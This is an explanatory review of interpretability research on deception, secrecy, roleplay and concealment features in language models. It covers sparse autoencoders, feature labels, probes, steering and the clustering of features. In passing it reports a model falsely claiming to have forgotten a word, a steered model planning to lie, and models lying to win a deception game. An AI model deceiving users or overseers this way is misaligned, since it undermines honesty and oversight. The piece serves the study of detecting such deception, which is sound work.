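# Deception, roleplay and concealment features in language models: what feature-mapping studies have found

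## How directions in a model's activations are found, named and tested

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue, and companies train such programs further to make chat assistants. To turn input into output, the model computes long lists of numbers that nobody designed by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Its researchers keep finding patterns in them that respond to lying, secrecy, cover stories and fictional characters, and people who worry about deceptive AI want to know whether such patterns reveal anything about the model's own honesty. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported an early set of these patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. They also warned against reading much into the finding, because knowing about lies, being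 able to lie and actually lying are different things. How well anyone can tell these apart depends on how researchers find, name and test the patterns.

### From tokens to directions

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call each token's list, as it is updated from layer to layer, a *residual stream*. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original list and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer consists of attention, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into probabilities for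 the next token.

An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers learn little from reading the entries one at a time, because the residual stream has no preferred axes. An engineer could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match, which would change the entries but not the model's behavior, the lengths of the activations or the angles between them. Researchers therefore treat an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry, and look for *directions*, which are fixed arrows in that space that track some property of the text. They measure how far an activation points along a direction with the dot product, multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results.

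The best-known example comes from older work that represented words as lists of numbers, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models generally store concepts this way. A good deal of evidence supports it, though Templeton and colleagues concede that researchers have not tested it very thoroughly, and some concepts may need several dimensions.

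A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model clearly represents more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used very small networks to show how the extra concepts might fit. They trained a network to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was active only rarely, the network stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles, an arrangement called *superposition*. Because the directions overlap slightly, one active feature can produce weak readings along the directions of others, which is known as interference. Rare features are seldom active together, so there is little interference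 between them. A large space has very many directions that are almost perpendicular, so a big model could hold far more concepts than it has dimensions. A weak reading along a "deception" direction may therefore come from some other feature.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a model mixes many rare features into each activation, the task is to unmix them without knowing in advance what they are. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on a large stock of activations while leaving the language model itself untouched. It has three ingredients. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder computes a strength for each feature *i* from the activation h:

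fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature, plus a constant list b₀:

ĥ = b₀ + Σ fᵢ wᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖wᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. It grows with the total strength of the active features, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues multiply each feature's strength by ‖wᵢ‖, the length of its decoder direction, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without changing the rebuilt activation.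 *SAGE* (2025), a later paper on explaining features, gives the penalty without this factor.

In a small invented example of the arithmetic, an activation has four entries, h = (3, 1, 3, 1), and an autoencoder has six features. Each feature's encoder list equals its decoder direction, which has length 1. Every offset is −0.5, and there is no constant.

| Feature | Direction w | w · h | Strength after offset and ReLU |
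|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.6, 0, −0.8, 0) | −0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.2 | 0 |

Only the first two features are active. The decoder adds 3.5 times the first direction to 1.5 times the second and gets (2.5, 1, 2.5, 1), which is close to the original. Feature 6 has a spurious reading of 0.2 because its direction overlaps slightly with the other two, which is an example of interference. The negative offset filters out that reading but also weakens the two real features. The squared error is 0.5, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × (3.5 + 1.5) = 0.5, so the loss is 1. The penalty leads training to favour features 1 and 2 over four features that each copy one entry, because features 1 and 2 can rebuild h exactly with a total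 strength of 4 + 2 = 6, while copying it takes 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder split into two in the next and eleven in the largest, so what one study calls "the deception feature" may also be several features in a larger autoencoder.

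An SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input. A *transcoder* is similar, but it is trained to reproduce the output of one part of a layer, usually the MLP, from that part's input. Its features represent steps of the computation, so researchers can trace how earlier features feed into later ones.

### How a feature gets its name

Training produces numbered directions without names. To name one, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature. A person or, far more often, another language model then reads the top passages (Templeton and colleagues display examples from the top 20) and writes a short description, called the feature's *label*. Researchers have few practical alternatives when there are millions of features.

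A feature's label depends on which texts researchers search for examples that activate it. Templeton and colleagues took their texts from two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, and point out that these contain none of the user-and-assistant conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude. If a feature activated most strongly when the assistant misled a user, the search would have missed those cases, and the label would describe the closest match in ordinary web text.

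A label can be right in two ways. It is *specific* if the concept is present when the feature is active, and *sensitive* if the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues tested specificity for four simple features by having a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating passages for each against a scoring guide. Strong activations matched the label very well and weak ones less so. The researchers found sensitivity much harder to measure, partly because a feature may represent something narrower than its top passages suggest. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. Texts written to fit the label "web development instructions" did not activate the feature at all, because it responded to one programming language, Dart.

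A feature's description can also misstate how strongly the feature activates on different passages, and scoring methods can easily miss the error. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) took 80 synthetic features and compared a correct description of each with one that named the same active passages but reversed which of them activated the feature more. Scoring methods that only register whether a feature is on or off gave the correct description the higher score for at most 22 of the 80. This matters for a feature that activates strongly on film dialogue and weakly on an assistant's reply, because an on-or-off check treats the two alike. Later studies also reuse labels, including wrong ones. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), 43.5% of the examined errors of a feature-explaining model traced back to poor automatic labels in the answer key.

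Even a perfect description of the texts that most strongly activate a feature shows only what the feature responds to. A feature could respond reliably to secrets without any later part of the model using it.

### Probes need marked examples

To build a *probe*, a researcher first picks a concept, then collects labeled examples, say 500 honest answers and 500 deceptive ones, records the model's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The simplest probe is one direction and a threshold. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains this with an imaginary model of three neurons. The researcher averages the activations over many texts about cats, gets a vector such as (0.8, 0, 0.35), and treats it as the cat direction. New activations that point the same way probably have to do with cats.

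Labels specify what a probe should find, but they are also its main weakness, because the probe learns only from the contexts in its training set. If every deceptive example was a villain's speech and every honest one an encyclopedia entry, the probe may have learned to detect villains. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find distinctions nobody thought to look for, but no single feature is guaranteed to match the distinction a researcher cares about. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured this gap for a related property, whether an answer is correct. In GPT-2 small, none of the 24,576 features explained as much as 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35%. This shows that a property can be easy to read from the whole activation even when no single feature captures it well. However, correctness is not the same as honesty, and a result from one layer of one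 small model may not generalize.

### Turning a direction up or down

To find out whether a direction does anything, researchers change it while the model runs. The simplest form of *steering* adds a fixed multiple of the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + c·w

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, use this form, with w scaled to length 1 and the same c at every token. A negative c pushes the activations in the opposite direction. In the toy case above, adding feature 1 with c = 2 turns (3, 1, 3, 1) into (4, 2, 4, 2). The size of c means little unless it is compared with the length of the model's activations. For Qwen3-1.7B, one of their models, they varied c between −1,000 and 1,000, and the activations had an average length of about 1,577. For Llama-3.1-8B, they varied c between −10 and 10, and the average length was 35.

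Templeton and colleagues did something slightly different, which they call *clamping*. They split the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one feature's strength to a chosen value v in the reconstruction, and put the error back unchanged. With directions of length 1 this amounts to

h′ = h + (v − fᵢ)·wᵢ

so the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was. Suppose feature 2 never exceeded 3 in the text collection, and someone clamps it at twice that maximum, v = 6. On the toy token, where its strength is 1.5, the clamp adds 4.5 times the direction. On a token where the feature is silent it adds 6 times. Adding a vector gives every token the same push, while clamping brings every token to the same level, and a clamp at zero removes the feature from the reconstruction altogether.

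Templeton and colleagues clamp features to multiples of their observed maximum activation, mostly between −10 and 10. Clamping a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum led Claude to describe itself as the bridge. They found that interesting effects usually required values outside the range seen in ordinary text, and that values around 100 times the maximum produced gibberish. So a typical steering experiment puts the model in a state it rarely or never reaches otherwise. Such an experiment can show that a direction can change the output in a certain way, but not whether it does so in normal use.

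Researchers often steer a feature once, at one strength, and treat its label as confirmed if the output fits. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen object that the same direction can have a different kind of effect at another strength. They also run tests that steer several features at once and tests that use random directions of matched size.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether features steer a model better than directions made from labelled examples. For each of seven concepts, they compared a feature with the difference between average activations on a few positive and a few negative texts. Both methods worked about equally well for two concepts, but only the feature steered usefully for the other five, including secrecy. However, they had picked the seven concepts because feature steering already worked for them, used very few texts to compute the comparison directions, and tuned the steering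 strengths by hand. They say the simpler method may do as well or better with more examples. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite later benchmarks in which simple baselines beat SAE steering.

### What counts as lying

A label such as "people pretending or lying" combines acts that philosophers distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) reports that no definition of lying is universally accepted. The traditional one has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade, who turns out to be hiding there, and the prisoner has still lied under the traditional definition. Some philosophers drop the condition that the speaker intends to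 be believed, so a frightened witness can lie even when he expects nobody to believe his testimony. Others add that the speaker must *assert* the statement, or put it forward as true, which excludes jokes and lines in a play.

For language models, it makes sense to define *lying* as asserting something the speaker represents as false, with the aim of being believed. The definition uses "represents" instead of "believes" because researchers can look for a representation of truth or falsehood in activations, but people dispute whether a model believes anything. The aim needs separate evidence, which is usually harder to get.

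*Deception* means causing or keeping up a false belief in someone for a purpose, by lying or by other means. It does not require a false statement, or any statement at all, since a person can deceive by wearing a fake police uniform. It does require a resulting false belief, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but only an attempt at deception. *Concealment* is withholding relevant information, by silence, evasion or a hedged answer, without necessarily stating anything false. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan would count keeping someone from a true belief as deception. Others hold that a person denied information is ignorant rather than mistaken. This distinction seems more useful for AI systems, because without it an assistant that declines to share a secret would be classed with one that makes something up. *Roleplay* is speaking as a character, whether or not the listener knows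 that it is one. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across a stated range of circumstances.

An actor playing Iago says many false things to Othello, but he is roleplaying rather than lying or deceiving, because nobody in the theatre is meant to believe them. Iago himself lies constantly, so a feature that tracks deception in text could respond strongly to every line, even though the actor is deceiving no one. An actor can also use a scripted line to deceive. In the encyclopedia's example, he delivers a line about his life being too short so that the audience will conclude he is really dying, and he has deceived them if they do.

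Whether roleplay is also deception depends on what the listener knows. A spy with a cover story is playing a character, but the sentry she meets doesn't know that. Her false uniform deceives him before she speaks, and if she then gives a false name, she also lies to him.

Suppose a company tells an assistant to keep a password secret, and a user asks for it. If the assistant says "I can't share that", it is only concealing the password, because the user still knows that one exists. "There is no password" is a lie if the model represents the sentence as false and produces it in order to be believed. If the assistant changes the subject and the user leaves thinking no password exists, whether this counts as deception depends on whether the answer served to produce that belief. The password stays secret in all three cases, so a study that records only whether it leaked cannot distinguish them.

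The last case is an answer that is evasive but literally true. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies, truthfully, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she went out with him last night. Mary has concealed their date without lying, and if John now believes she did not see Valentino, she has deceived him. A probe trained on false statements might not flag her answer, because it contains no false statement.

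None of these four cases amounts to a disposition. The spy may lie on every assignment and never to her family, so calling her disposed to lie is incomplete without saying where and to whom. One misleading answer from a model is a single event, and so is one feature activating on one token.

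## What text the deception, secrecy and roleplay features respond to

Templeton and colleagues found a set of deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The model is several generations out of date, but the researchers printed five short excerpts for each feature they discuss, taken from the 20 passages that activated it most, so readers can compare each label with the text.

### Five features in Claude 3 Sonnet

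The autoencoders had too many features to read through, so the researchers searched for relevant ones. Usually they wrote a prompt about a concept and checked which features were most active on it. Often they used several prompts and kept only the features active on all of them and inactive on contrasting ones. Claude wrote some of the prompts, including some about AIs pretending to be good. The researchers came across the internal-conflict feature when they asked Claude to forget a word, which a model of this kind cannot do. Claude claimed to comply, and the feature was active just before that reply.

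The excerpts for *secrecy or discreetness* (feature 1M/268551, where the prefix gives the autoencoder's size) are varied. Two are film dialogue, one about black ops and one about blood that must flow only in the shadows. In the others, one person advises a reader that they needn't tell anyone what they did, another imagines a man helping a synagogue under a pseudonym, and a third worries about secret court orders.

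The example texts for *Biding time and hiding strength* (34M/24580545) are all dramatic. One man keeps silent for nearly ten years, an army is too weak to win something back, and another character has waited years for the perfect moment for revenge.

The *Treacherous turns* feature (34M/29589962) is named after an AI safety term for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop, but none of its five excerpts is about AI. Four are complaints about companies and officials, such as platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate a market and prosecutors who break their word after a confession. In the fifth, a film character wonders whether a woman would leave him as soon as things went her way. An appendix describes the feature as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event, which fits the excerpts much better.

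The excerpts for *influence and manipulation* (34M/21750411) are milder than the label suggests. They include a question about staying on the boss's radar while working from home, a line about getting back on a bureau chief's good side, and the saying that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach. The excerpts for *internal conflicts and dilemmas* (1M/284095) include a character in a terrible quandary, a forum user annoyed by an arbitration clause, and a hobbyist with mixed feelings about a lawsuit.

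Sorting the 25 excerpts by type gives these counts:

| Feature | Film, drama or other narrative | Social commentary | News | Instructions or advice | First-person assistant speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Biding time | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treacherous turns | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Internal conflict | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **11** | **0** | **2** | **0** |

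The excerpts are only about a hundred characters long, so another reader might classify a few of them differently. For example, one of the comments counted under internal conflict is a reaction to a news story. The sample is also small, and the researchers picked the excerpts as representative.

Templeton and colleagues also printed excerpts for four neutral features (the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure), which provide a baseline for these counts. Only 3 of those 20 excerpts are screen dialogue and most of the rest are forum comments, so the forum comments in the earlier counts mostly reflect the text collection. The Pile, one of the collection's two sources, includes film and television subtitles as well as comments from Hacker News, a forum for people in technology.

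The dialogue is more distinctive, but it isn't unique to deception. For the features the researchers call empathy and sycophantic praise, all ten excerpts are dialogue. Any feature about how people treat each other seems likely to have many of its strongest examples in drama.

The appendix has a longer list headed "Deception and social manipulation", with ten features and short descriptions that Claude mostly wrote. The subjects include people who fool others, lie about what they have done, or get close to someone for an ulterior motive, and things that seem benign but are dangerous underneath. None of the ten descriptions mentions an AI or an assistant. Two of the features, for text expressing an opinion and for expressions of empathy, have little to do with deceit. The appendix also lists betrayal between friends under power-seeking and spying under situational awareness, so a count of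 a model's "deception features" based on such headings partly reflects how the features were grouped.

### Labels in public dictionaries

Explicit roleplay labels appear in a dictionary for another model, Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B. The company Goodfire trained autoencoders on this model and published the results in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used six of the features in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* to study when models claim to be conscious. The labels of these six include "Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions", "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". Another label describes instructions to keep up a roleplay by concealing an artificial nature.

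That last label shows how easily roleplay can be confused with deception. A user who tells a chatbot to play a human and never admit to being a machine knows that it is one, so a feature for such instructions could be very active even when nobody is being misled.

Goodfire has since withdrawn its demo and programming interface, but Neuronpedia hosts the autoencoder and has given the features automatic labels of its own. Besides a label, Neuronpedia lists the tokens that a feature makes more likely if its direction acts straight on the model's output, and the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Four entries show how much features with similar labels can differ:

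| Model | Automatic label | Texts searched for examples | Tokens the feature promotes | How often it is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | phrases related to deception and concealment | web pages | deception, deceive, disguise, false | 1 token in 430 |
| Gemma 2 9B | elements related to betrayal and deception in a narrative context | The Pile | them, someone, Dr, Mr | 1 token in 87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | deception, lying, dishonesty | chatbot conversations | deception, lying, deceit | 1 token in 740 |
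| Llama 3.3 70B | will not lie | chatbot conversations | say, admit, said | 1 token in 7,100 |

Neuronpedia's catalogue includes a GPT-2 feature that seems to relate to words for disguise. A Gemma 3 27B feature in the catalogue is broader. It also promotes words for lying in Hindi, Bengali and Chinese, so it isn't tied to one English spelling. A Llama 3 8B feature there mostly promotes a single word family, including "lie", "lies", "lying", "lied" and "liar".

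The Gemma 2 feature is less convincing as a betrayal feature. According to Neuronpedia, it is active on more than 1% of tokens, which is high for a feature specific to betrayal, and it promotes titles and pronouns. It may respond to stories about people in general, with betrayal prominent among the strongest examples. The Llama feature that Neuronpedia labels "will not lie" promotes "say" and "admit", which would fit the phrase people use before a frank remark, as in "I won't lie, I have to say I hated it". If so, the feature is mostly active in candid remarks.

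Labels also vary with the person or model that writes them. Neuronpedia lists three automatic labels for one feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, all variations on deception, dishonesty and trickery. Its labels for another feature range from misinformation to lying. Misinformation can be an honest mistake, so a reader who sees only one of those labels could misunderstand what the feature detects.

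Some feature labels for Google's Gemma models mention news, which does not appear in the Claude excerpts. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) worked with two features whose labels name a kind of text as much as a kind of act, "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". They also worked with more general features for betrayal, manipulation and secrecy in interactions.

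*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) has the longest list for Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. It reports 112 deception features in Qwen3-4B, found with transcoders. In the prompts, the researchers gave the model a random string such as "xhf2l1jk", told it to keep the string hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They picked out words like "private", "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt and traced which features these words fed into, then which later features those fed into, up to the output. They kept the features that were linked to secrecy, concealment or negation and that flipped the model's answer when steered.

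The full list is much narrower than the term "deception features" suggests. Of the 112 entries, 29 have the one-word label "secret". Only two labels contain the word "deception", and none refers to lying. Some have the opposite sense, such as "reveal", "disclosure" and "unveiling". The list centers on secrecy because Lim and colleagues began their search from words about secrecy and define deception as deliberately withholding information at the user's explicit request, which is concealment rather than lying. The list contains 108 distinct features, since one appears three times under slightly different labels and two others appear twice.

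### Why stories and talk about people dominate

Templeton and colleagues were not surprised to find such features, because the varied text used in training includes "countless stories of humans betraying each other", as well as stories about yes-men and killer robots. A model predicts the next line of a spy film better if it represents who is hiding what from whom. Text that makes deceit explicit is mostly fiction, or people talking about other people. Someone who lies in a product review rarely admits it there, whereas a film usually shows the audience the deception.

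The autoencoder's training data, like the texts searched for excerpts, contained no conversations between a user and Claude, so learning a feature for something that happens only when an assistant answers a user would not have lowered its training loss. If Claude had a distinct pattern for misleading a user, the autoencoder could easily have missed it, or split it among features learned from other text.

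The excerpts fit a feature for deceit in general just as well as a feature for characters who deceive. Even if a feature responded equally to a film villain's deceit and the assistant's own, a search through web text would return only passages about the villain. The internal-conflict feature is the best counterexample to the idea that the learned features are only about fictional people, because its excerpts are drama and forum posts, yet it was active in an assistant conversation.

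A change of data could explain Goodfire's labels. For an earlier autoencoder, on Llama 3 8B, Goodfire tried several datasets and found that LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, gave the most effective features for chat. Chatbot users often ask the model to play a character, so a labelling model given such conversations has many chances to produce a label such as "the assistant is actively roleplaying". This comparison is loose, because the models and labelling methods also differ. A cleaner experiment would train two autoencoders for the same model, one on web text and one on conversations, and compare their deception features.

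A feature's strongest examples can also mislead readers about what else it responds to. The transit feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds most strongly to trains, tunnels and bridges, but it also responds weakly to mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. A secrecy feature that responds most strongly to film dialogue could likewise respond weakly to unexpected texts, including some closer to what an assistant writes.

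### The act or its vocabulary

A feature that is active whenever someone deceives would be far more useful than one that is active whenever a text contains words like "secret" or "betray". The Claude excerpts help somewhat in telling the two apart. All five texts for internal conflict contain "quandary", "conflicted" or "torn", so that feature could be responding to a small set of words. Three of the five for biding time contain a form of "bide". The five for treacherous turns share no obvious keyword, but in each one someone gets what they wanted and then changes their behavior, a pattern that a word detector would have trouble recognizing.

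Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text alone, but Claude also accepts images, and a feature for backdoors in computer code was active on photographs of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. This feature evidently responds to something more general than programmers' jargon. The researchers also found that turning up the secrecy feature made Claude plan to lie, so that feature can affect more than word choice. Neither result shows that a deception feature is active when deception occurs and inactive when deception is only mentioned.

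Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, ran a direct test of this kind on reasoning features rather than deception features. Earlier researchers had looked for reasoning features by comparing ordinary text with text in which a model works through a problem, and choosing the features with the largest difference in activity. But worked solutions also contain many words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that detects those words would also be selected.

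Ma and colleagues first repeated the selection, taking the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They measured the separation with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. For each feature, they then found the tokens that activated it most, inserted a few of them into ordinary text, and measured how much the feature's activity rose. They tried single words, short phrases and words with their usual context, at several positions, and recorded the strongest effect.

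Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens, depending on the combination. That range counts effects as small as *d* = 0.2, and taking the best of several attempts makes a positive result more likely. If only large effects count (*d* of at least 0.8), the share is 23% to 66% across the 14 combinations with the main models. Even this lower range is a problem for the usual way of choosing such features.

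Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, then tested whether the remaining features really detected reasoning. It guessed what each one responded to and wrote matching text that contained no reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of someone thinking aloud. It also paraphrased passages of real reasoning to try to stop the feature from activating. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, but the test was very strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and many features with decent labels would probably fail. Ma and colleagues add that a model may spread its reasoning over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

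They also offer a mathematical reason to expect word detectors. Suppose that activations on reasoning text have the form

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. They assume that g has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, all at right angles. Each of these then has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1). An autoencoder with the sparsity penalty λ, using exactly these directions, does best if it shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero.

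Suppose, for illustration, that a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.25. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. If the rest spreads over 100 directions, each component is typically around 0.1, and nearly all of them become zero. The theorem in the paper guarantees that at most about 1.4% of the rest's squared length remains, although it started as large as the cue. Real autoencoders learn their directions instead of being given them, so this idealised example doesn't prove anything about an actual feature.

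Deception seems likely to have the same structure, since people deceive in many ways but talk about it with a small set of recurring words. The Qwen list looks especially likely to include features that respond to those words, because Lim and colleagues started from such words in the prompt. Also, 90 of the list's 112 entries are in layers 0 to 12, and Ma and colleagues avoided early layers in their own study because those layers mostly process individual words. The Claude excerpts vary in wording, which makes a detector for one word less likely, but a detector for a family of related phrases could still account for them.

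A similar test for deception would need to separate words about deception from deception itself. One set of texts could be recipes and gardening tips with the words "secret", "lie" and "pretend" added. The other could contain lies told without such words, such as a seller who has just read that a car's brakes are failing and tells the buyer it drives perfectly. A feature that activates on the first set but not the second is responding to vocabulary.

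DeLeeuw and colleagues come close to the second half of such a test. They put models in a game where lying about one's team was the best way to win, and found that most of the features labelled as deception were inactive during most of the lies. This is evidence against those features tracking the act of lying. But the game's rules include a law against lying, so the transcript presumably contained words about lying. Features that simply detect such words should have responded to them, so perhaps the labels were wrong.

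## In what sense these features form a cluster

Features with related labels may have nothing else in common. Lim and colleagues call the ten most frequent features in their Qwen study a cluster because the features affect one another inside the model. Templeton and colleagues use the word for features in Claude 3 Sonnet whose directions lie close together, and other researchers use it for features that are active in the same texts. Deception features could have any one of these properties without the others.

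### Angles between directions

Researchers usually measure the angle between two directions u and v by its cosine:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a large model, a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance. The squares of a direction's cosines with the d axes of a space add up to 1, so they average 1/d. A random direction therefore has a typical cosine of about 1/√d, positive or negative, with any fixed direction. The residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 dimensions, so the typical size is about 0.011, and a cosine of 0.1 is about nine times that.

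This chance level is too low for some comparisons. Among a million random directions, the one closest to a given feature will typically have a cosine of about 0.05 with it. Learned directions are also spread unevenly through the space. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the features of Gemma 2 2B vary much more along some axes than others, especially in the middle layers. If a set of directions filled only 100 dimensions evenly, unrelated pairs would typically have a cosine of 0.1. A fairer baseline is the cosine between random pairs of features from the same autoencoder.

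Templeton and colleagues used cosine similarity to map the neighbourhoods of three features, drawing neighbours from all three of their autoencoders. They found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away, and one for the Isle of Skye further still. The features around an immunology feature formed distinct clusters, including one for weakened immune systems and, well apart from the rest, one for immunity in legal and social contexts.

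The third map matters most here because it is centred on the internal-conflict feature that was active just before Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. Templeton and colleagues write that this neighbourhood "does not cleanly separate out into clusters". A region about balancing tradeoffs is near one about opposing principles and legal conflict, while emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are further away. None of the themes they name is deceit or secrecy, so this feature's neighbours seem to be mostly about hard choices. The paper doesn't describe the neighbourhood of any of its deception features.

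Templeton and colleagues drew these maps with UMAP, a program that arranges points on a page so that each one stays near its closest neighbours. This distorts other distances. At most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from each other, but thousands can be in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even if 100 features are all at right angles to each other, UMAP must place some pairs closer together than others, and a reader may see groups that don't exist. The sizes of groups and the gaps between them are also unreliable, so the observation that guilt is relatively far from legal conflict would be more convincing with the cosine similarities between the original feature vectors.

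High cosines also don't show how the features in a group are arranged. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, points out that features for the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, which can't be inferred from knowing only that their cosines are high. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes groups of features that vary together and jointly form one geometric object, much as cells in an animal's hippocampus each cover one part of the surrounding space. Evasiveness might work like this, with different features covering a slight hedge, a change of subject and a flat denial, but this is speculation.

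### Activity in the same texts

Li and colleagues also grouped features by co-occurrence, without using their directions. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 were active with a strength above 1. They cut the documents into blocks of 256 tokens, used at most four blocks from each document, and counted two features as occurring together if both were active anywhere in the same block.

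They tried several ways of turning these counts into a score. The one that agreed best with the angles was the phi coefficient:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁• m₀• m•₁ m•₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. The four terms under the root are the totals for each feature being active or inactive. Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they are unrelated, they should share about 10 blocks, and φ is 0. If they share 50, then

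φ = (50 × 850 − 50 × 50) / √(100 × 900 × 100 × 900) ≈ 0.44

The choice of score affects how closely related two features appear. Li and colleagues also tried the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of blocks in which both features are active or both are inactive. It is 0.90 for the related pair and still 0.82 for the unrelated one, because both features are usually inactive.

When Li and colleagues divided the features into two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose features split into one group for long scientific papers and another for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings. They chose the number of groups themselves, since the clustering method returns as many as the user requests.

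The groups also occupy different regions of the space. Li and colleagues show this in two-dimensional pictures, but they tested it on the full directions. They compared the groups with a second grouping based only on cosines, and the agreement was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's group from its direction did 74 standard deviations better than one given random directions. These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with so many features even modest agreement would be extremely unlikely by chance.

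The film-dialogue features from Claude would probably have counterparts in the dialogue group, but that wouldn't make them a deception cluster. The same group presumably contains features for greetings, insults and interruptions, and Li and colleagues don't single out deception features. Unrelated features can look connected because they occur in the same genre of text. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 blocks are dialogue, and a secrecy feature and a greeting feature are each active in a random half of those blocks and nowhere else. Both will be active in about 50 blocks, so φ across all 1,000 blocks is again 0.44, although φ within the dialogue blocks is 0. A study of deception features would have to compute φ separately for each kind of text.

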